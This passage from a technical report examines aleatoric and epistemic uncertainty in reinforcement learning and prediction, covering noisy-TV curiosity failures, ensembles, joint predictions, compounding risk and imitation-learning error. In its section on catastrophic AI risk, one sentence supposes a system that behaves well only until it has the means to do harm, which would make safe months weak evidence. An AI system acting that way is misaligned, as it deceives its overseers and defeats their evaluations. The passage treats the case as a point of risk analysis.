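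This is the noisy TV problem, named after a thought experiment about an agent that finds a television showing random images. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested it in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the last room. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while agents with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random, learning became drastically slower, although some agents did reach the goal consistently after very long training. Curiosity had worked well in a wide range of video games, and the researchers had not noticed the problem there, probably because most of those games contain little randomness.

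*How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, which also proposed the first remedy, a reward for errors that shrink over time. In the 2022 paper's method, the agent predicts the noise variance as well as the next observation, and subtracts that variance from the squared error. On the slippery patch this would leave a reward of 14 − 10 = 4, the part of the error that the robot can still reduce by learning. The method fails if the predicted variance also includes all of the network's own error, because the reward is then zero although the robot still has something to learn.

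Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested agents in a grid of rooms where one action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. Their agent kept exploring, but an agent rewarded for plain prediction error did not. Random network distillation, which rewards an agent for errors in predicting the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network, also failed, although many researchers had thought it immune to such noise.

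Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to rewarding progress. Their reward is the logarithm of the error expected from the previous version of the model, minus the logarithm of the current version's error. If the error on the slippery patch falls from 14 to 10, the reward is ln(14/10), or about 0.34. If it stays at 10, the reward is zero. The agent never has to estimate how much of the error is noise.

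They tested this on a simulated car in a valley, with an extra action that froze the car and returned a random observation. The table shows how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Source of the curiosity reward | Coverage without the random control (%) | Coverage with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 91.2 | 61.0 |
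| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Prediction error minus predicted noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Prediction error on features the agent can influence | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Learning progress lost the least coverage, but its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version was small compared with the variation between runs. Without noise, the ensemble explored more than learning progress did. The last method in the table ignores anything the agent's actions don't affect, which protects it from a television that is always on but not from one the agent controls.

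An agent distracted by noise may still succeed at its task. In the noisy TV test of *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent using random network distillation spent two to four times as long in the television room as a goal-directed agent. Yet the television reduced its success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-directed agent.

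The same confusion could affect planners that have no explicit curiosity reward. Lines examined PILCO, which learns to control machines from very little data and uses only the total uncertainty about its costs. In three simulated pendulum tasks, PILCO learned efficiently when a high share of that uncertainty was epistemic. This association fits the theory but does not prove that the epistemic share made the learning efficient.

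### Three models and two patches of floor

Ensembles resisted the television fairly well because their members can agree that an outcome is unpredictable. The best-known use of this property in control is by Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. As in the deep ensembles described earlier, each network predicts a mean μ and a variance v, here for the next state. For an observed value y, its training loss is

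(y − μ)²/v + log v

A larger v reduces the first term but increases the second. If the average squared error at some input is e², the loss is smallest at v = e², so a network with the right mean learns the noise variance. Each network trains on its own random resample of the record, in which some transitions appear several times and others not at all. The networks learn nearly the same function where the record is dense, but their predictions differ more where it is thin because the resamples differ more there.

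Suppose three networks predict how far, in centimetres, the robot will slide on two patches. The robot has crossed patch A only a few times and patch B many times.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average variance | Variance of the means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | mean 1, variance 2 | mean 4, variance 3 | mean 7, variance 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Patch B | mean 4, variance 8 | mean 4, variance 9 | mean 4, variance 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

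For patch A, the noise estimate is the average of the members' variances, (2 + 3 + 4)/3 = 3 cm². The average of the three means is 4, and the means differ from it by −3, 0 and 3, so the epistemic estimate, which measures disagreement between members, is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6 cm². The total is 9 cm². The formula in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) gives the same total by averaging v + μ² over the members and subtracting the square of the overall mean: (3 + 19 + 53)/3 − 4² = 9.

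A single score of 9 would not distinguish the patches. On patch A, most of the uncertainty is epistemic, so a few test crossings should help. If more crossings moved the three means to 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2, and the variances averaged 3, the total would fall to about 3.03. On patch B, more crossings would change little, and the robot should slow down or go around.

Three ensemble members give only a rough estimate of disagreement. The calculation above treats them as the complete set of plausible models, but if they are a sample from a larger set, the usual correction divides by 2 instead of 3 and raises the epistemic estimate from 6 to 9. Charpentier and colleagues warn that a finite ensemble is not guaranteed to give meaningful estimates for extreme inputs. Chua and colleagues found that a network's predicted variance, which serves as the noise estimate, may take arbitrary values far from its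 training data. An ensemble also fails to separate the two kinds of uncertainty when all its members share a mistake, as in the ensemble that reported its own bias as noise.

Chua and colleagues plan several steps ahead by simulating 20 possible paths with five networks. They can assign each path to one network from start to finish. The variance among paths from the same network, averaged over networks, then measures noise, and the variance between the networks' average paths measures ignorance. If a path switched networks at every step, the effects of noise and of disagreement between networks would be mixed.

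In their experiments, ensembles of networks that predicted a variance did best on every task except balancing a pole on a cart. Single networks that predicted a variance came next, followed by ensembles that did not, and then single networks that did not. On a simulated running robot, the full method needed an eighth as much data as a leading method without a dynamics model. These results show that planning benefits from representing both kinds of uncertainty. They do not show that it benefits from separating them, because the planner chose the actions with the highest average reward over all simulated paths, which requires only the combined distribution. The researchers left exploration based on epistemic uncertainty to future work.

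### Learning the distribution of returns

Some agents learn the whole distribution of returns for each action instead of only the average. They commonly do this by learning a set of quantiles, which are values that the return falls below with given probabilities. For the 90% quantile, the training loss adds 0.9 for each point the estimate is below an observed return and 0.1 for each point it is above. The loss is smallest when 90% of returns lie below the estimate.

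With plenty of data, the spread of the quantiles reflects the noise in the return, including noise from all later steps, but it does not measure epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the robot has crossed a patch only once, without sliding. A distribution that fits this record perfectly puts all its probability on "no slide" and has no spread, although one crossing is little evidence about the patch. For an action the robot has never tried, the network's quantiles are arbitrary and may be close together or far apart.

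Clements and colleagues train two networks that each predict a set of quantiles. They estimate noise as the covariance between the two sets, and epistemic uncertainty as half the average squared difference between them. For example, if one network places three quantiles of the return at 1, 4 and 7, and the other places them at 3, 4 and 5, the covariance is (3 + 0 + 3)/3 = 2, and half the average squared difference is (4 + 0 + 4)/6, or about 1.33. The variances of the two sets are 6 and 0.67, and their average, 3.33, is the sum of the two estimates. An agent that used the spread of a single network would therefore, on average, count the 1.33 of epistemic uncertainty as noise.

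The method used for the three-model ensemble would make the same mistake. It would find no disagreement, because the networks in this example have the same mean return, and would classify all 3.33 as noise. Comparing quantiles shows that the networks disagree about the size of the noise. In the cliff experiment, the agent that estimated noise from one network's spread overestimated it, took longer to find the safe path and fell more often while learning.

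### Separate corrections for a robot arm

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, tested whether different causes of uncertainty need different corrections. They used a trained policy that stayed fixed throughout, and the task was to reach for a cube, grasp it and lift it with a simulated robot arm. They added random errors to the arm's readings of its joints and the cube, changed the physics (for example, by doubling the cube's mass), or did both.

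Their controller calculates two signals at each step. The first, which they call aleatoric, is the distance of the current observation from those seen in normal operation, adjusted for how much the readings usually vary. If this distance is greater than it is for 95% of normal observations, the controller replaces the observation with an average of five fresh readings, which cuts the noise variance to a fifth. The second signal, which they call epistemic, is the gap between how the observation changes after an action and the average change that five networks predicted. When this gap is unusually large, the controller reduces the size of the action by 30%.

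Noisy readings could raise the second signal too. To prevent this, the researchers trained the networks to predict the clean change whether the observations were clean or noisy. They also had to set the threshold during a short run of the policy. A threshold taken from the recorded data would have triggered the correction on more than 98% of normal steps, because prediction errors were five to ten times larger when the arm ran in a closed loop.

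For comparison, a combined controller made both corrections whenever either signal was high. Each controller made 1,000 attempts under each condition, with the following success rates (%).

| Controller | No disturbance | Noisy readings | Doubled mass | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 100.0 | 63.8 | 72.4 | 44.6 |
| Always average readings | 97.4 | 89.2 | 64.8 | 57.3 |
| Always reduce actions | 88.6 | 58.4 | 78.3 | 50.2 |
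| Combined | 96.8 | 80.6 | 70.1 | 59.4 |
| Separate | 99.6 | 94.2 | 84.2 | 80.4 |

Applying the wrong correction lowered success below that of the original policy. Always reducing actions cut it from 63.8% to 58.4% when only the readings were noisy, and always averaging readings cut it from 72.4% to 64.8% when only the mass had changed. With the doubled mass, the combined controller scored 2.3 points below the original policy. That gap alone could be chance, but the controller scored 2.3 to 3.4 points lower under all four tested changes to mass or friction.

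The two signals responded to different disturbances. With noisy readings, the first signal was high on 85.2% of steps and the second on 1.8%. With the doubled mass, the first was high on 6.1% of steps, close to its normal rate of 4.8%, and the second on 12.4%. The 12.4% rate was fairly low because the cube's mass affects the arm only while the arm is gripping or holding the cube.

The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" fit these signals loosely. Many researchers use distance from normal observations as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, and an unfamiliar but perfectly measured position would also increase that distance. The experiment is better described as separating faulty sensing from changed physics. The averaging step relies on the simulator, which can produce five new readings of the same moment. A real arm would have to filter its past readings instead, and the gain might be smaller.

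Kumar and colleagues applied the same idea to tracking pedestrians in video, where a controller chose among five detection models of different sizes. It learned to switch to a larger model when the epistemic signal rose, but not when the image was only noisy. This used 58.2% less computation than always running the largest model, and detection quality differed by 0.4%. A controller that used a single combined uncertainty score saved only 44.6% of the computation, because it also switched to larger models on blurred images, where they could not improve detection.

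## How independent noise and shared mistakes add up over many steps

On a single step, an error of a given size does the same harm whether it comes from noise or ignorance. Over a long task, errors from ignorance can do far more harm because the same mistake repeats, whereas random errors partly cancel.

Suppose the robot's wall sensors fail, so it has to walk the corridor by aiming straight ahead. At every step it lands slightly to one side. Part of this error is a fixed offset c, because a mechanic set the steering slightly wrong and nobody knows by how much or in which direction. The rest is noise e_t, which is independent from step to step. Given what the engineers know, both have mean zero, and the offset has variance τ² and the noise has variance σ².

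After T steps the total sideways error is Tc + e_1 + … + e_T. Multiplying c by T multiplies its variance by T², while the variances of the independent noise terms simply add:

Var(total error) = Tσ² + T²τ²

The T² term comes from the covariances between steps. Each step has variance σ² + τ², so the T steps contribute T(σ² + τ²). Any two different steps have covariance τ² because they contain the same offset, so the T(T − 1) ordered pairs contribute T(T − 1)τ². The total is again Tσ² + T²τ².

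The table uses σ² = 1 cm² and τ² = 0.04 cm², so the offset is typically a fifth as large as the noise.

| Steps | Variance from noise (cm²) | Variance from the offset (cm²) | Standard deviation of the total (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 16 | 6.0 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 400 | 22.4 |
| 400 | 400 | 6,400 | 82.5 |

The independent noise and the shared offset contribute equally to the variance at T = σ²/τ², here 25 steps. The offset causes less than 4% of the variance in a single step, so an engineer who tested single steps could reasonably ignore it, but it causes 80% over 100 steps. These figures assume that errors only add. A robot that could detect the walls would correct some of its errors, and an unstable robot would magnify them.

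The T² term arises when the same error affects every step, but epistemic errors do not always work this way. If the corridor had twenty patches, each with its own unknown slope, and learning one slope would not help the engineers estimate the others, the variance from their ignorance would grow only in proportion to T. Random noise can also be shared across steps. If a cleaner mops the whole floor on a random half of mornings, one chance event affects every step of that day's walk. Epistemic errors are still shared more often, because a policy usually relies on the same model at every step.

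Many real offsets drift. If the correlation between the offsets at two steps is multiplied by ρ for each step between them, their contribution to the total variance over a long task approaches Tτ²(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 19Tτ² when ρ = 0.9. This contribution eventually grows in proportion to T, as it would for independent offsets, but an engineer who assumed independence would underestimate it by a factor of 19.

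Long-term investors in shares face the same sum. Pastor and Stambaugh (2009), in *Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?*, start with an investor who knows the variance of yearly returns, σ², but has to estimate their mean from n years of data. The variance of her estimate is σ²/n, so the variance of her k-year return, divided by k, is σ²(1 + k/n). With 206 years of data and a 50-year horizon, this is 24% higher than σ².

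With actual shares, bad years tend to precede better ones. This makes some covariances negative, which is why shares are commonly thought to be less risky over long periods. Pastor and Stambaugh found that the investor's uncertainty outweighs this effect. They estimated that the variance per year over 50 years is at least 1.3 times the one-year variance. Uncertainty about how expected returns will change made the largest positive contribution, so a fixed unknown mean is only part of the explanation.

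### Two coins over a hundred tosses

The fair coin and the trick coin from the start of the report are the two extremes of the formula. For the fair coin, σ² = 0.25 and τ² = 0, so the number of heads in 100 tosses has a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5. For the trick coin, σ² = 0 and τ² = 0.25. It produces either 100 heads or none, so the variance is 2,500 and the standard deviation is 50. If the bettor knows nothing about the coin, σ² = 1/6 and τ² = 1/12, and every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The variance is then 850 and the standard deviation is about 29.

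All three coins have the same marginal prediction, meaning the probability of each result for one toss. They differ in their joint predictions, meaning the probability of each combination of results over several tosses. For two tosses of the fair coin, each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. The trick coin lands heads twice with probability 1/2 or tails twice with probability 1/2, and mixed results are impossible.

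This difference affects decisions. In a problem from Osband and colleagues, a player has 100 tosses to get as many heads as possible and chooses one of the two coins each time. She should start with the trick coin. If it lands heads, she keeps tossing it and gets 100 heads. If it lands tails, she switches to the fair coin and can expect 49.5 heads from the other 99 tosses. Her average is 74.75 heads, compared with 50 if she tosses only the fair coin. She could not work out which coin to start with from the marginal predictions alone, because they give both coins a 50% chance of heads.

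*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) extends the problem to K coins, one of them a trick coin and the rest fair. A player with perfect marginal predictions can't tell which coin to test, so on average she needs a number of tosses proportional to K to find the trick coin. With joint predictions, she can identify it before the first toss.

Some decisions don't need joint predictions. A player who had to commit to one coin in advance and cared only about the average would expect 50 heads from either, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the terms depend on one another. Joint predictions are useful when she can react to what she observes, when she cares about the spread of results, or when her reward depends on a combination of outcomes. Wen and colleagues give an example of the last case, in which a service recommends two films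 to a customer who may have either of two tastes, and succeeds if she likes at least one. Two broadly appealing films each have a 62% chance of pleasing her, but there is a chance of more than 10% that she will like neither. If the service instead picks two specialised films, one for each taste, each has only a 50% chance, but she is almost certain to like one of them.

Wen and colleagues also prove that good joint predictions are enough for near-optimal choices in a class of repeated decisions. An agent chooses among K actions, each of which pays 1 with an unknown probability and otherwise 0. Its regret is the expected reward it loses by not choosing the best action every time. The agent simulates m rounds of outcomes, infers the payoff probabilities from them, and takes the action that looks best, which is a version of Thompson sampling. If the joint predictions have an error of at most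 ε, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions), then

Regret(T) ≤ √(½KT log K) + (K/√(2m) + √(2ε))T

The first term grows with the square root of T, so its loss per step shrinks over time. The other two terms each add a constant loss per step, one from simulating only m rounds, which longer simulations reduce, and one from inaccurate predictions, which a better model reduces.

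### Getting joint predictions from a model

Many models predict only the next outcome, but a modeller can build a joint prediction by feeding each simulated outcome back in as if it had been observed. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, use this to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The average of m simulated outcomes has variance

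τ² + σ²/m

which is the formula for the sum divided by m². As m grows the noise averages out, and the variance between the averages of different simulated sequences approaches τ². A single-step prediction has variance τ² + σ² and gives no way to divide it.

Mittal and colleagues prove that an agent using Thompson sampling with only single-step predictions can have regret proportional to T. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0 and another gives 0.5 on average, with noise of standard deviation 1. Even after the agent has learned these numbers exactly, about 31% of its single-step draws for the better action will be below zero, and each of those draws will lead it to choose the worse action. They also compared single-step and many-step prediction on simulated data, using transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In a choice between two actions over 100 steps, simulating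 many steps reduced regret by up to 60%. When the task was to choose which data points to label, it reached the same accuracy with nearly ten times fewer labels. The method depends on the model being consistent, meaning that feeding its simulated outcomes back in should leave its predictions unchanged on average, because those outcomes contain no new information about the world. Mittal and colleagues show that several network designs meant for this purpose do not guarantee this consistency.

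Tests of single predictions can miss large differences between models. Osband and colleagues compared seven methods on small simulated classification problems. The methods' average errors, measured in Kullback–Leibler divergence, ranged only from 0.122 to 0.130 when predicting one label, but from 0.947 to 1.375 when predicting ten labels jointly. On ten labels, an ordinary ensemble scored 1.356, barely better than a single network at 1.367. An ensemble with a fixed random function added to each member's output, which keeps the members from agreeing where they have little data, scored 1.015. Success in a repeated decision task correlated strongly with the quality of joint predictions but not significantly with the quality of single predictions.

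Large ensembles require a lot of computation, so Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, add a small network with an extra random input to an existing model. Holding that input fixed across several predictions makes them share the same possible mistake, much as Chua and colleagues' planner kept each simulated path on one network. On ImageNet images, the combined model made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters in total than two of those networks. They also prove that a model with small errors on single predictions can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas small errors on joint predictions guarantee nearly optimal decisions.

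### When one failure ends the task

Uncertainty about something that affects every step makes the sum over those steps more variable, but it can also make a long run of successes more likely. This matters for tasks that a single failure would end, and for estimates of catastrophic risk. There is little empirical evidence about catastrophes caused by AI, and as Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, experts often give their best guess as a single probability. The risk over a longer period can't be calculated from that probability alone.

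Suppose the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe in its first month of operation is 5%. If the risk is 5% every month, independently of earlier months, the chance of a catastrophe within 60 months is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

But the 5% might instead express doubt about which kind of system we have. There is a 95% probability that it is completely safe and a 5% probability that it causes a catastrophe as soon as it starts. The risk over 60 months is then still 5%, and anyone alive after the first month can conclude that the system is safe.

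Beliefs between these extremes give a total risk between the two. If the monthly risk is equally likely to be 0 or 10%, the first month's risk is again 5%. Over 60 months, a catastrophe is almost certain if the monthly risk is 10% and impossible if it is 0, so the total risk is about 50%.

| What the 5% means | Risk within 12 months | Risk within 60 months | Risk in month 13, after 12 safe months |
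|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh 5% risk every month | 46% | 95% | 5% |
| A monthly risk of 0 or 10%, equally likely | 36% | 50% | 2.2% |
| A safe system (95%) or an immediate catastrophe (5%) | 5% | 5% | 0% |

The ordering in the table holds generally. If p is the unknown monthly risk, the chance of surviving T months is the average of (1 − p)^T over the possible values of p. Because (1 − p)^T is a convex function of p, this average is at least as high as (1 − p)^T calculated at the average risk. Someone who is unsure about a constant monthly risk, but compounds her average estimate as if it were certain, will therefore overestimate the total risk.

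Both aleatoric and epistemic risk can compound, depending on whether the risk is independent from one month to the next. Suppose a random event during training permanently determines whether a system will be dangerous. That risk is aleatoric, but running the system for longer doesn't increase it. Many machines come close to this pattern, since new hardware and software fail most often soon after first use.

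Epistemic uncertainty can also compound. Suppose a system gives a disastrous answer to 1% of possible questions, and nobody knows which ones. The set of bad questions never changes, so the uncertainty about any given question is epistemic. But a user who asks 100 unrelated questions has about a 63% chance of getting at least one disastrous answer, the same as if each answer had an independent 1% chance of being disastrous. If she asks the same question 100 times and the system always answers it the same way, the chance stays at 1%.

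The falling risk in the table's last column also depends on the assumption that a dangerous system is equally dangerous every month. A system that behaved well only until it had the means to do harm would also pass twelve safe months, so those months would be weaker evidence of safety. For such a system, the probability that it ever becomes dangerous may be easier to estimate than a monthly risk. The timing still matters to people who plan to run a system for a limited period, or who could use the time before the danger to prepare.

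Engineers meet the same problem when several parts of a structure or machine can fail. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty may make failures statistically dependent, and that modellers may overlook this if they misclassify the uncertainty. They give examples for systems with several components and for reliability over time. The system's design determines whether this dependence raises or lowers the risk. As TU Delft's *System Reliability* explains, a series system fails if any component fails, while a parallel system fails only if all of them do.

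Two components with the same unknown failure probability p show the effect exactly. Suppose that their failures are independent once p is known. The probability that both fail is the average of p², which equals

(E[p])² + Var(p)

and the probability that at least one fails is 2E[p] − (E[p])² − Var(p). The variance of p, which measures the engineers' ignorance, increases the risk for a parallel system by exactly as much as it reduces the risk for a series system.

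For example, the robot may have two emergency brakes, either of which can stop it, each with an average failure probability of 5%. If 5% is the known rate and the brakes fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.25%. If both brakes share a rate that is equally likely to be 0% or 10%, that probability doubles to 0.5%. If there is a 5% chance that the whole design is faulty and neither brake will ever work, it is 5%, and the second brake adds no protection. Analysts of nuclear plants call this kind of dependence state-of-knowledge correlation. Guidance from EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, covers how to include it in risk calculations.

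A long task that needs every step to succeed is a series system whose components are the steps. Researchers often predict how well AI agents will handle longer tasks by compounding a per-step failure rate. This prediction is too pessimistic if some tasks are harder than others and the rate is an average over all of them.

### The variance of a return and its ceiling

Most tasks are neither a plain sum of errors nor a test that one failure ends. The robot collects rewards along the way, and a slide at step six can affect all the rewards that follow. A recursion keeps track of these effects. Let V_t(s) be the average total of the remaining rewards when the robot is in state s at step t, and let M_t(s) be the variance of that total. The law of total variance gives

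M_t(s) = Var(r_t + V_{t+1}(s′) | s) + E[M_{t+1}(s′) | s]

where s′ is the next state. The first term is the variance that this step adds, through its own reward and through its effect on the robot's prospects. The second is the average variance still to come. After the last step M is zero, so an engineer can start there and work backwards.

The recursion still includes the covariances between steps. A slide towards the wall lowers V_{t+1}, the expected value of all the later rewards, so the recursion includes the slide's lasting effects at the step when it happens. The contributions of all the steps, averaged over the states that the robot may reach, add up to the variance of the whole return from a given starting state.

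In the recursion, each toss of the fair coin adds 0.25 to the variance of the number of heads, for a total of 25 over 100 tosses. For the trick coin, the state has to include what the bettor knows. She expects 50 heads before the first toss and either 100 or 0 after it, so the first toss contributes 50² = 2,500 and the other 99 contribute nothing. Shared ignorance therefore appears as one large term at the step where she learns which way the coin always lands.

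The recursion also limits how far variance can compound. If the return always lies between 0 and R, its variance can't exceed R²/4, the variance of a return that is equally likely to be 0 or R. The steps' contributions can't add up to more than this, however many steps there are, so if some contribute a lot, the rest must contribute little.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, apply this ceiling to an expert who chooses some actions at random. They take the change each random choice makes to her expected return, square it, average it, and add up the averages over all T steps. They use the law of total variance to prove that this sum is at most the variance of the return, and so at most R², whereas bounding each step separately by R² would give TR². As a result, their bound on how much worse a cloned policy performs than the expert does not depend explicitly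 on the number of steps. The result requires that R stays fixed, that the learner's type of model can represent the expert's policy, and that the complexity of this type of model does not grow with the horizon, as when one set of parameters serves every step. When they trained policies to imitate a simulated walking robot for different lengths of time, with the total reward rescaled to the same range, the gap between policy and expert did not grow with the horizon.

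The ceiling is less helpful when longer tasks offer larger total rewards. If the robot earns up to one point per step, then R = T and the ceiling is T²/4, which grows as fast as the variance from a fully shared mistake. The trick coin's variance reaches this ceiling exactly, since 100²/4 = 2,500. The ceiling also doesn't limit the variance of the robot's position, which can keep growing while the reward stays at zero.

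A low variance can also mean that a task is likely to fail. Suppose the system with an independent 5% monthly risk earns one point if it lasts the whole period without a catastrophe, and nothing otherwise. Over 14 months, success and failure are about equally likely, so the variance of its return is close to the maximum of 0.25. Over 60 months, the variance is only 0.044 because the system will almost certainly fail.

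## How feedback damps or magnifies a small error

When the robot walked the corridor without wall sensors, its sideways errors simply added up. With working sensors it can steer back towards the centre line, so each step starts with only part of the previous error. Let x_t be its sideways distance from the centre line after t steps. A simple model of the walk is

x_{t+1} = a·x_t + e_t

where e_t is independent noise with mean zero and variance σ², and a is the share of the offset that is left after one step. If a = 0.9, steering removes a tenth of the offset at each step. If a = 1, it removes nothing, as in the walk without sensors. If a is above 1, the offset grows by itself, for example because the floor slopes away from the centre line and the steering is too weak to compensate.

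A slide of size e still contributes a^j·e to the offset j steps later. If the robot starts on the centre line, the variance after T steps is therefore

Var(x_T) = σ²(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^{2(T−1)})

This sum equals σ²(1 − a^{2T})/(1 − a²), or Tσ² when a = 1.

| a | Variance after 10 steps (in units of σ²) | Variance after 50 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 5.3 | levels off at 5.3 |
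| 0.95 | 6.6 | 10.2 | levels off at 10.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | grows in proportion to T |
| 1.05 | 16 | 1,270 | grows exponentially |
| 1.1 | 27 | 65,600 | grows exponentially |

The largest variance in the table is about six times the smallest after 10 steps, and more than 12,000 times after 50.

Feedback also limits the effect of an error that repeats at every step. A constant steering error c produces an offset that approaches c/(1 − a), which is 10c when a = 0.9. With the values used for the walk without sensors (σ² = 1 cm² and τ² = 0.04 cm²), the total variance levels off at about 5.3 + 4 = 9.3 cm². Without feedback, it would reach 50 + 100 = 150 cm² after 50 steps.

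### A wrong estimate of the steering

Suppose the floor slopes so that an uncorrected offset grows by 15% per step. The engineers program the robot to steer back by 20% of its offset, and expect a = 1.15 − 0.20 = 0.95. But the steering is worn and moves the robot only half as far as they think, so a = 1.15 − 0.10 = 1.05. The engineers expect the variance never to exceed about 10σ², but it reaches about 1,270σ² after 50 steps.

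The floor is equally noisy in both cases, but the engineers' epistemic error about the steering determines whether feedback damps that noise or magnifies it. In a closed loop, the effects of the two kinds of uncertainty can therefore multiply as well as add.

The usual split of the variance can hide this. If the engineers think 0.95 and 1.05 are equally likely values of a, they should expect a variance of about 640σ² after 50 steps, which is the average of the variances for the two values. The robot's average position is the centre line in both cases, so all 640σ² counts as aleatoric under the law of total variance. Yet by testing the steering, the engineers would learn whether to expect 10σ² or 1,270σ², and could correct the program.

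### Exponential error without noise

Feedback can magnify an error even without noise. With a = 1.05, an initial offset of 1 millimetre grows to about 11 millimetres in 50 steps, even on a perfectly predictable floor. A cloned policy always makes some small error, so its results depend on whether feedback damps or magnifies that error.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that cloning a steady expert can fail badly even on a system that is itself stable. In the paper's setting, states and actions are continuous, the current state and action determine the next state exactly, and the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic, so there is no noise in the environment or the demonstrations. The learner sees n demonstrations but does not know the dynamics, and can neither practise nor ask the expert for more.

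They also assume a strong form of stability. If two runs start from different states x₁ and x₁′ and take different actions u_k and u_k′, the gap between them satisfies

‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρ^t‖x₁ − x₁′‖ + Σ_k Cρ^{t−k}‖u_k − u_k′‖

where ρ is below 1 and the sum runs over the steps so far. The effect of any disturbance therefore fades exponentially. This holds both when the expert is steering and when the actions are fixed in advance, a condition known as open-loop stability.

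The core of the proof is a pair of systems that produce identical demonstrations. Each has a state with two coordinates, p and q, and a policy that chooses two actions, u and v. With the parameter that the researchers used in their simulation, the next values p′ and q′ are

System 1: p′ = 1.125p + 0.1875q + u and q′ = −0.1875p + 0.75q + v

System 2: p′ = −0.969p + 0.1875q + u and q′ = 0.75q + v

If the policy does nothing, every deviation eventually fades in both systems. In system 1, p would grow by 12.5% per step on its own, but a positive p pushes q down, and q then pulls p back.

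The two experts respond differently to p, but when p = 0, both choose u = −0.1875q and v = 0, which cancels the effect of q on p. In demonstrations that start with p = 0, p stays at 0, so they contain no information about which system is real or how its expert would respond to other values of p.

Near zero, a smooth policy that copies these demonstrations must have roughly the form u = αp − 0.1875q, where the learner has to guess α. Copying the expert removes the effect of q on p that had kept system 1 stable. Each step now multiplies p by 1.125 + α in system 1 and by −0.969 + α in system 2. p shrinks only if α lies between −2.125 and −0.125 in system 1, and between −0.031 and 1.969 in system 2. No value of α satisfies both conditions, and the best compromise, α ≈ −0.08, enlarges p by about 4.7% per step in either system, or roughly tenfold over 50 steps.

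In the full construction, the small error in p originates in another region, where some demonstrations start. The expert's action there follows a curved function that a finite record cannot determine exactly. The learner's mistake in that region moves p slightly away from zero, and the feedback then magnifies this deviation.

Let ε_n stand for the size of error achievable on the expert's own states with n demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for every learning method that returns a "simple" policy, some system in their family leads to an error in use of at least a constant times

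min(1.05^T ε_n, 1/(ML²))

A policy is simple if its action depends only on the current state, its average action varies smoothly, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state. L limits how steeply the average action can change with the state, and M limits how quickly that slope can change. The factor 1.05^T is about 11 when T is 50 steps, 130 when T is 100, and 17,000 when T is 200.

The bound applies to behaviour cloning and to any other method that learns from the demonstrations alone. It is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that most robots behave this way, but it shows that exponential compounding can arise solely from ignorance of the dynamics. A learner given the dynamics could avoid it by choosing only among policies that keep the real system stable.

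The result is worse if the system is stable only while the expert controls it. Simchowitz and colleagues construct such systems in which the error grows at least as fast as 2^T ε_n, up to a fixed ceiling, for any learning method or type of policy. Their proof requires the number of state coordinates to grow with the logarithm of the horizon.

They also simulated a stable system of the first kind. They trained policies on 8,192 demonstrations, ran them for up to 32 steps, and measured the largest deviation in a direction where the expert stayed at zero. As training continued, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but its deviation when run rose. Random actions caused larger deviations at first, but these did not accumulate, and they ended up smaller than those of every learned policy. This measure favours random actions because it ignores how well a policy copies the expert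 in other directions, but cloning had still made a stable system unstable.

Discrete actions, such as chess moves or words, differ because a learner can often match the expert's choice exactly. The loss from its mistakes then grows at most polynomially with the horizon. The bound by Foster and colleagues that did not depend explicitly on the horizon relies on such exact matches. With continuous actions, a learner can come within 1/n of the right action on average and still almost never choose it exactly. Rounding actions to a grid does not solve the problem, because the rounding error can compound too.

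### Policies that do not commit to one response

The first lower bound applies only to simple policies, so a more complicated policy may escape it. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has a single coordinate,

x_{t+1} = ξρx_t + u_t

Here ρ is known and greater than 1, while ξ is unknown and either +1 or −1. This is like the robot whose steering a mechanic may have connected backwards. A smooth policy that always responds with u = kx multiplies the error by either ρ + k or −ρ + k, depending on ξ, and at least one of these has a magnitude greater than 1.

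A policy that alternates between −ρx and +ρx does much better. One of the two responses cancels the error exactly, so x reaches zero within two steps whichever sign is correct. A policy with memory can instead learn ξ from the result of its first action. A deterministic policy without memory can also succeed if its response switches sign over ever smaller intervals near zero, but such a policy is far from smooth.

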